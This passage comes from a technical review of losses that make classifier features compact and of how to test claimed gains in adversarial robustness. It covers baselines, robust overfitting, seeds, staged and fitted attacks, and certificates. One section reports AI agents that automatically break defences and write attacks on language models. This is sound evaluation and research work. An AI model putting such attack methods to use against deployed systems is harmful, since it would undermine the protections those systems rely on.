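There are also signs that some attacks were not working properly. Running PGD for more steps slightly raised AFA's accuracy, though the extra steps should do at least as much damage. Park and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, using PGD to maximise the AFA loss on the finished network. It succeeded on 28.99% of the images, compared with 42.23% for ordinary PGD. They took this as evidence of robustness, but an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one provides little evidence about the defence. Maximising the AFA loss, like maximising the joint loss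 used by Mustafa and colleagues, pulls an image towards all the wrong classes at once.

The most useful result comes from adding AFA to a method that was already strong. Park and colleagues took a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES and a million synthetic images, and trained the same design again with AFA as an additional loss. Clean accuracy rose from 90.91% to 91.79%, but there was no measurable gain in robustness, with accuracy under AutoAttack going from 63.07% to 62.94%. The combination needs two attacks in each training step, one for each loss, which roughly doubles the most compute-intensive part of training.

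### Prototypes that double as classifier weights

Adv-DPNP, the method that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues proposed in 2025, goes back to class centres but avoids some of the earlier problems. It uses one vector per class, $c_j$, both as the class centre and as the classifier's weights for that class, so features that approach the centre also raise the correct score. Each centre has a fixed length of 40, though its direction can change. The features themselves are not normalised. For an image with features *f*, the main loss is

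$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPP}} = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{c^{\top}f}{40},\,y\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|f - c_y\|_2^2,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of the class scores. The squared distance pulls the features to the correct centre and so fixes their scale as well. A separate loss pushes each centre away from its nearest neighbour, most strongly when the two are close. The last part is a TRADES-style smoothness loss.

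Adv-DPNP applies its main loss to both the clean image and its adversarial version, so it enforces local and global compactness together. The Max-Mahalanobis loss would have done the same if it had been applied to both during training.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues let only clean images move the centres, since they feared that adversarial examples would drag the centres out of place. Their published pseudocode is less clear on this point because it includes the smoothness loss, which also depends on the altered images, in the centre update. Anyone who reimplements the method should check how the released code handles the gradient.

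They compared all methods on a ResNet-18 with the same training schedule, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons available:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
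| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, Adv-DPNP was 0.98 points more accurate than adversarial training, or 1.4 standard errors, and 0.18 points more accurate than TRADES. At smaller budgets of 2, 4 and 6 brightness steps, it beat adversarial training by 0.49, 0.50 and 0.19 points, less than its 0.85-point lead on clean images. Its 3.25-point gain in clean accuracy over TRADES is too large to be sampling error. However, the cross-entropy loss on clean images could explain part of the difference from adversarial training, and no experiment removes one loss at a time.

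The features changed far more than the robustness did. On altered CIFAR-10 images, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread fell from 0.161 under adversarial training to 0.084 under Adv-DPNP. The smallest angle between two class centres increased from 65 to 94.5 degrees, close to the maximum of 96.4 degrees for ten equally spaced classes. TRADES had a ratio of 0.254, the second worst of the five adversarially trained networks, but scored slightly higher than adversarial training under AutoAttack.

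Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues checked for gradient masking by running PGD with up to 500 steps, with up to 20 restarts, and with an adaptive attack that maximised the whole training loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 52% and 54% in all these tests but fell to 49.18% under AutoAttack, so the adaptive attack was about four points weaker than AutoAttack. Part of the adaptive attack's loss rewards moving the features away from the correct centre in any direction, the same flaw that weakened the first attacks on the Max-Mahalanobis loss. An attack that targets each wrong centre in turn would be a better test.

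### Recent losses used without adversarial training

Two recent methods drop adversarial training altogether and rely on the arrangement of clean features. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, reserve a block of features for each class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five, and the 12 left over belong to no class. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty on the features outside the correct block:

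$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CCAR}} = \frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j\in O_y} h_j^2,$$

where $O_y$ is the set of features that class *y* should not use. Nothing pulls images together within a block, and the features are not normalised, so the network could lower the penalty by shrinking them and enlarging the classifier's weights.

Samanta and colleagues prove that the prediction of a classifier with this structure cannot change if the features move less than a certain distance. Like the margin condition, this result does not establish how far a small change to the pixels can move the features. They also prove that random noise in the features rarely crosses the gap between blocks, but an attacker does not choose directions at random.

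Samanta and colleagues found similar results on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. CCAR was more accurate than cross-entropy training under Gaussian noise and the one-step FGSM, but no better under 20 steps of PGD. They suggest that the method does not change the network's curvature around each image in a way that resists iterative attacks. CCAR does help with mislabelled training data. With 90% of CIFAR-100's training labels corrupted, a linear classifier on its features reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for cross-entropy.

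*3D-ANC*, the 2025 defence for point clouds, has much larger reported gains. Its classifier has fixed, equally spaced class vectors that can only rotate together. One loss draws the projection of each object's features onto its class vector towards a set value. Another compares the features *h* with $\bar h_y$, the average features of the object's own class, and $\bar h_k$, those of the nearest other class:

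$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FDL}} = -\cos(h, \bar h_y) + \cos(h, \bar h_k).$$

This loss pulls feature vectors towards the average of their own class and pushes them away from the nearest other class. It uses cosines, so the length of the vectors has no effect.

On ModelNet40, a dataset of 40 kinds of object, the method raised the average accuracy of a network called DGCNN over five attacks from 27.2% with no defence to 80.9%. The adversarially trained baseline scored only 28.6%, and on two other networks adversarial training did worse than no defence, which suggests that it was badly matched to the attacks. Some of the attacks were also weak. The undefended DGCNN kept 69.6% accuracy against one that deletes points and 34.6% against one that shifts them.

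The ablation gives another reason for caution. On the PointNet network, the fixed classifier alone accounted for 38.1 of the 39.3 points gained. It raised accuracy under an iterative gradient attack from 1.6% to 78.5% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points. The Max-Mahalanobis loss, which also used fixed, evenly spaced centres, likewise showed a large gain in robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, but that robustness later vanished.

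Four further attacks, which preserve an object's shape, reduced PointNet's average to 63.6% with 3D-ANC and 24.7% without it. All nine attacks are general methods from earlier papers. The size of the gain remains unsettled until someone attacks the fixed classifier directly, for instance by moving the features towards each wrong class vector in turn.

### The reported gains side by side

The gains below are in percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, except for 3D-ANC and CCAR.

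| Method | Baseline | Reported gain | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet loss (Mao and colleagues) | Adversarial training | 4.8 under PGD with 20 restarts | AutoAttack, with a lead of 3.4 over what is probably the same baseline |
| Hypersphere embedding (Pang and colleagues) | Adversarial training | 5.4 under PGD | Adaptive PGD, with a lead of 0.9; no lead under AutoAttack in a matched CIFAR-10 test |
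| Contrastive loss (Bui and colleagues, 2021) | Adversarial training, ResNet18 | 1.5 under AutoAttack | AutoAttack, but with a loss of 1.4 on a ResNet20 |
| Feature scattering (Zhang and Wang) | Adversarial training | 60.6% robust accuracy | None; 7.4 below adversarial training under AutoAttack |
| AFA (Park and colleagues) | Adversarial training | 13.9 under AutoAttack, over a weak baseline | AutoAttack, with a lead of 2.5 over the best baseline; no lead when added to a strong method |
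| Adv-DPNP (Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues) | Adversarial training | 0.98 under AutoAttack | AutoAttack, with a lead within sampling error |
| *3D-ANC* | Undefended DGCNN | 53.7 on average over five attacks | General point-cloud attacks only |
| CCAR (Samanta and colleagues) | Cross-entropy training | Higher accuracy under noise and FGSM | FGSM; no lead under PGD |

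## Designing a test of a claimed gain

AFA and hypersphere embedding lost most or all of their lead when someone else trained the baseline. A test of a compactness loss should therefore start with the baseline, before any strong attack.

### Matching the baseline

The baseline and the new method should differ only in the compactness loss. Both need the same architecture, data, training attack, number of epochs, rule for choosing the final weights and amount of tuning effort. Published comparisons often don't meet these conditions. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) listed the settings behind 21 adversarial training methods. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 and training from 30 to 300 epochs, and settings varied even among methods that shared an architecture.

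Differences in training settings can change robust accuracy by more than the gains reported for compactness methods. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Switching the optimiser from gradient descent with momentum to Adam lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. The code for TRADES and a later implementation of plain adversarial training use different weight decay and different settings for the training attack, such as the random noise it starts from. Together, these differences changed robust accuracy by about 5 points.

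In a method such as ADR, weight decay also keeps the scale of the features stable, so its best value with a compactness loss may differ from its best value without one. The tester should try the same range of values for both networks and choose the best for each on held-out images. The baseline should also get as many tuning runs as the new method.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

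The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, can make a gain appear where there is none. Training for longer rarely makes a network worse on test images in standard training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it can in adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. By the end of training, robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on altered training images had kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

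If a paper reported its new method at the best checkpoint and plain adversarial training at the last one, the new method would appear 8.2 points better on the CIFAR-10 network above even if its added loss did nothing. Using the last checkpoint for both is fairer but can still mislead. A compactness loss that only slows overfitting would score higher at the last epoch, even though stopping the baseline earlier might have worked just as well.

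Rice and colleagues showed that early stopping accounted for the apparently substantial advantage of TRADES over plain adversarial training. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6%, but plain adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint with the same architecture and attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. Overfitting may also explain part of the lead of Mao and colleagues' triplet loss. According to the settings that Pang and colleagues list, the triplet network trained for 30 epochs after the first learning-rate cut. Mądry and colleagues' network trained for 100 epochs after its first cut, which left much more time to overfit.

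Researchers can avoid this problem by holding out 1,000 training images, attacking them after every epoch, and keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. With a ResNet-18, this gave Rice and colleagues 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the checkpoint on the test set itself. However, if the only attack on the held-out images is a short run of PGD, this method will favour any epoch at which PGD happens to fail because of misleading gradients. Adding a second attack with a different loss reduces this risk.

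### Several seeds

Each setting needs several training runs with different random seeds. If five seeds give gains of 0.9, 1.4, −0.2, 1.1 and 0.8 points, the mean gain is 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.55. Five runs therefore barely distinguish this gain from zero. The interval covers only the variation between runs, and the sampling error of the test set adds further uncertainty.

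A test should report the result of every run, because a mean can hide an occasional failure. The failure that Li and colleagues found in seven of ten TRADES runs would show up quickly, but if only one run in ten failed, a test with five seeds would miss it 59% of the time. Li and colleagues also point out that TRADES resembles logit pairing, an earlier method that pulled the logits of paired images together and that researchers abandoned because its robustness was unreliable.

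### Separating the parts

A method with several losses needs a control for each. For ADR, this means testing every combination of the local compactness, global compactness, smoothness and entropy losses, including none of them. That gives 16 combinations, or 80 training runs with five seeds each. A small network can show which combinations are worth repeating on a large one. ADR trains on both clean and altered images, so its baseline should do the same.

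These invented accuracies show why every combination matters:

| | Without smoothness | With smoothness |
|---|---|---|
| No compactness loss | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Local and global compactness | 49.6% | 50.2% |

A paper that compared only the full method with plain adversarial training would report a gain of 2.2 points. The compactness losses add 1.6 points without a smoothness loss but only 0.2 with one, so anyone who already uses a smoothness loss has little reason to add them.

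A larger smoothness weight or a larger β in TRADES can raise robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy, so the tester should train the baseline at several weights and plot the two accuracies against each other. The compactness loss helps only if it reaches a point above that curve. Another useful control replaces the compactness losses with a penalty on feature vector length that ignores class. If this works equally well, the arrangement of the classes was probably not the cause of the gain.

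### Measuring whether the features became more compact

Since a network can lower a compactness loss just by shrinking its features, a better measure compares distances within the same network. For a test image *x* of class *y*, let

$$q(x) = \frac{\max_{x'\in B_\varepsilon(x)} \|f(x')-f(x)\|_2}{\tfrac12\,\min_{j\neq y}\|\mu_j-\mu_y\|_2},$$

where $\mu_j$ is the average of the clean training features of class *j*. The numerator is the largest displacement of the features, and the denominator is half the distance from the correct centre to the nearest wrong one. Let *s*(*x*) be the distance of the clean features from the correct centre, divided by the same denominator. By the margin condition, a nearest-centre classifier is certain to be right if *q*(*x*) + *s*(*x*) is below 1.

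If the centres are 10 units apart and the largest displacement is 4, *q* is 4/5, or 0.8. Halving all the features gives 2/2.5, which is still 0.8. Reducing the largest displacement to 2.5 without moving the centres lowers *q* to 0.5, because the geometry itself has changed.

Nobody can compute the numerator exactly, so the tester has to estimate it with PGD, maximising the displacement instead of the classification loss. The estimate should be the largest displacement that this or any other attack produces. It is still only a lower bound, so a drop in *q* could mean that the attack has become less effective. The median and 95th percentile over the test set are better to report than the maximum, which depends on a single image.

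The measurement has to use test images, because training features can collapse almost completely without making the network robust on new images. *RDI* uses only clean test images and groups them by predicted label. True labels are better, because a predicted label puts a misclassified image in the class it resembles, which makes the classes look tighter than they are.

The ratio *q* can help explain a gain in robustness but can't establish one. A network could separate the classes widely along features that *g* ignores, which would lower *q* without making the label any harder to change.

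### Attacking in stages

The attacks should start with standard ones and become more specific to the defence:

1. Run AutoAttack on the whole test set and record which of its four attacks succeed on each image.
2. Repeat the gradient attacks with more steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
3. Target every wrong class in turn.
4. Run a gradient-free attack with more queries than AutoAttack allows.
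5. Attack with an objective that fits the network's features and the rule that turns them into a label.

The baseline should face the same attacks with the same effort. Otherwise, the comparison is unfair to whichever network received more attention.

The number of steps in the second stage depends on the network. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, as many as the attack needed to converge. Restarts are most useful on images that are close to failing. Liu and colleagues found that most of the images on which an attack eventually succeeded had relatively high attack losses early on, so a tester can stop attacking the others sooner. They also found that the best starting points differ between networks. On some networks, attacks worked better from points where the correct class had a higher score than on the clean image, and Liu and colleagues suspected gradient masking in those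 networks.

The third stage adds the most on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100, for example, AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only nine of the 99 wrong classes. In the fourth stage, adversarial examples made on another network are a poor substitute for querying the model directly. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time.

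### Fitting the objective to the defence

Tramèr and colleagues recommend keeping an attack as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a suitable loss, and adding complexity only when simpler attacks fail. This makes it easier to see why an attack failed. In a defence with many components, attacking the one or two that determine the label is often enough. The loss must also be consistent, so that a higher value always means a stronger attack.

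For a network that picks the class with the highest logit, the Carlini–Wagner loss satisfies these principles:

$$\ell(x') = \max_{j\neq y} z_j(x') - z_y(x').$$

The attack can maximise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit. This loss is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. Adding the compactness loss to it would make it less consistent with misclassification, as in the designers' own adaptive attacks on the prototype conformity loss and Adv-DPNP. For a nearest-centre classifier, the equivalent loss is the squared distance to the correct centre minus the squared distance to the nearest wrong centre.

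A consistent loss can still be hard to optimise. *Auto-ART* describes work on imbalanced gradients, where one term of the attack loss dominates the other and pulls the search in a poor direction. An attack that treats the terms separately did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

Another option is to imitate the features of a different image. The attacker chooses a clean image $x_t$ from another class and minimises

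$$\|f(x')-f(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

If the features match exactly, *g* must give both images the same label. This avoids gradient masking in *g*, though not in *f*. Tramèr and colleagues applied the same idea to logits, which fooled a standard classifier every time and mostly evaded its detector. They warn that adversarially trained networks are much harder to steer this way. On such a network, the result may work better as a starting point for the Carlini–Wagner loss than as a standalone attack.

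### When the training attack is too weak

The training attack needs the same scrutiny, because a loss that weakens it can leave a network less robust than plain adversarial training would. Tramèr and colleagues found an extreme example in k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is accurate only over very short distances. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had a reported robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of each image, and 100 steps of this attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

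During training, PGD had found few damaging perturbations for the network to learn from. A compactness loss could have a milder version of this effect if it makes PGD less reliable. To check, the tester can attack a sample of training images with both the training attack and a much stronger one. If switching to the stronger attack lowers accuracy much more on the new network than on the baseline, the new network probably trained on weak adversarial examples.

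### Counting the worst case for every input

AutoAttack's rule for its own four attacks should extend to every attack in the test, so that an input counts as robust only if all of them fail. Suppose that three attacks run on five inputs, all of which the network gets right when unaltered:

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |
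| 2 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | No |
| 3 | Correct | Wrong | Correct | No |
| 4 | Correct | Correct | Wrong | No |
| 5 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Yes |

Suppose three attacks each fool a network on a different one of five inputs. Accuracy is 80% under each attack, so the average and the minimum across attacks are also 80%. But an attacker who can try all three will fool the network on three of the five inputs, so its robust accuracy is 40%. An input therefore counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, including every restart, target class and step size tried.

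Robust accuracy is an average over images, so it doesn't show how easily the weakest ones fail. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, gave a few training images the wrong label and, after training, searched for small perturbations that would make the network predict the original labels. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and 1% of the images relabelled, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the relabelled images whose false label the network had learned. An ordinary attack with the same budget succeeded on only 36.82% of correctly classified images.

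The two figures measure different things. A relabelled cat still looks like a cat, so it is not surprising that a small change restores the label "cat". The audit can't replace a standard comparison, but it can supplement one, for example by showing whether a compactness loss makes such exceptions easier to reverse.

### Warning signs of a failing attack

Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest an attack is failing when the network is not actually robust:

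- A one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. The longer attack is probably getting stuck.
- A gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, although the second has more information.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. They suggest trying 100,000 or more points within the budget.
- A much larger budget barely lowers accuracy.
- Accuracy stays above zero when the budget has no limit. The attacker could then replace the image with any other, so a working attack should always succeed.

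Comparing attacks image by image helps because two attacks may both reduce accuracy to 50% while succeeding on different images. If only the weaker attack succeeds on an image, the stronger one needs improvement. The last two signs are easy to spot in a plot of accuracy against budget.

Passing all these checks does not prove that a defense is robust, because that would require showing that no attack works. Athalye and colleagues say that the list may not cover every case of masked gradients, and the prototype conformity loss passed its designers' checks but failed under AutoAttack.

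### Evaluation by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the work of attacking a defence. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could break published defences for image classifiers without help. The agents broke most of the defences written as clean teaching exercises, but only about a third of those in real research code. People struggle with research code too. Of 211 defence papers with public code, Carlini and colleagues could get the code of only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each. An agent's results are easy to check, because a program can measure the network's accuracy on the images the agent produces.

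In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have since written attacks on language models that outperform more than thirty published methods, mostly by recombining and tuning parts of existing ones. It proposes such attacks as the minimum standard for testing a defence. For a compactness loss, this would mean giving an agent the code, both trained networks and equal computing time on each.

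The task still has to require a strong attack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses the one-step FGSM as its main gradient test, which a network with masked gradients could easily pass. If a capable agent fails to break a defence, that is useful evidence of robustness, but like any other failed attack, it isn't proof.

### What certificates can and cannot settle

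Only a certificate can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which a verifier proves robustness to every perturbation within the budget. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate. It doesn't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy, because that claim already allows for failure on half the images.

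Certificates can show that a new network is more robust than the baseline if its certified accuracy is higher than the baseline's accuracy under attack. Suppose the new network has a certified accuracy of 40% and an accuracy under attack of 52%, while the baseline's accuracy under attack is 50%. The new network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 52%, so it could be more or less robust than the baseline. If its certified accuracy were 51%, it would be more robust than the baseline on this test set, whatever attacks came later.

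Compactness methods are far from such a result. Certificates are hard to compute for large networks and often far too conservative, as *RDI* notes, and much of the work on certified training uses a convolutional network with only seven layers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear leaders. These methods bound how much a network can stretch distances, and the argument for compact features lacks such a bound.

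Some certificates use the arrangement of the features directly. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the earlier methods it compares against. But its budgets limit the length of the whole perturbation to at most 1.0, which is too short to change every pixel value by 8/255.

A certificate also depends on its assumptions and on the program that issues it. Randomised smoothing, for example, certifies a classifier that averages predictions over noisy copies of an image, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. *Auto-ART* notes that a benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers. A proof about exact numbers also may not hold for a computer's rounded arithmetic, a problem that *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses.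 *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) verifies the certifier itself. Its certified accuracy on MNIST was only 0.3 points below the best from unverified programs, though with a budget far smaller than the usual 0.3 per pixel.

### The conclusion each outcome permits

| Outcome | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears when both networks use the same checkpoint rule | Robust overfitting in the baseline created the gain |
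| The gain is smaller than the uncertainty across seeds and test images | The test is too small to show whether the loss helps |
| Robust accuracy rises and clean accuracy falls | The loss helps only if no setting of the baseline offers as good a trade-off |
| The smoothness loss alone does as well as the full method | Compactness adds nothing measurable to smoothness in this setting |
| Robust accuracy rises but *q* and *s* do not fall | The loss may help, but probably not by making the features more compact |
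| *q* or *s* falls but robust accuracy does not rise | The features may be more compact, but this did not make the network measurably more robust |
| The gain holds under AutoAttack but disappears under a fitted attack | The evidence for the gain was an artefact of weak attacks |
| A warning sign appears | The accuracy figure is unreliable until a better attack explains the sign |
| The gain holds in every stage and across seeds | The loss probably helps for this architecture, dataset and budget, unless a better attack appears |
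| Certified accuracy exceeds the baseline's accuracy under attack | The new network is more robust on these test images, provided that the certificates are sound |
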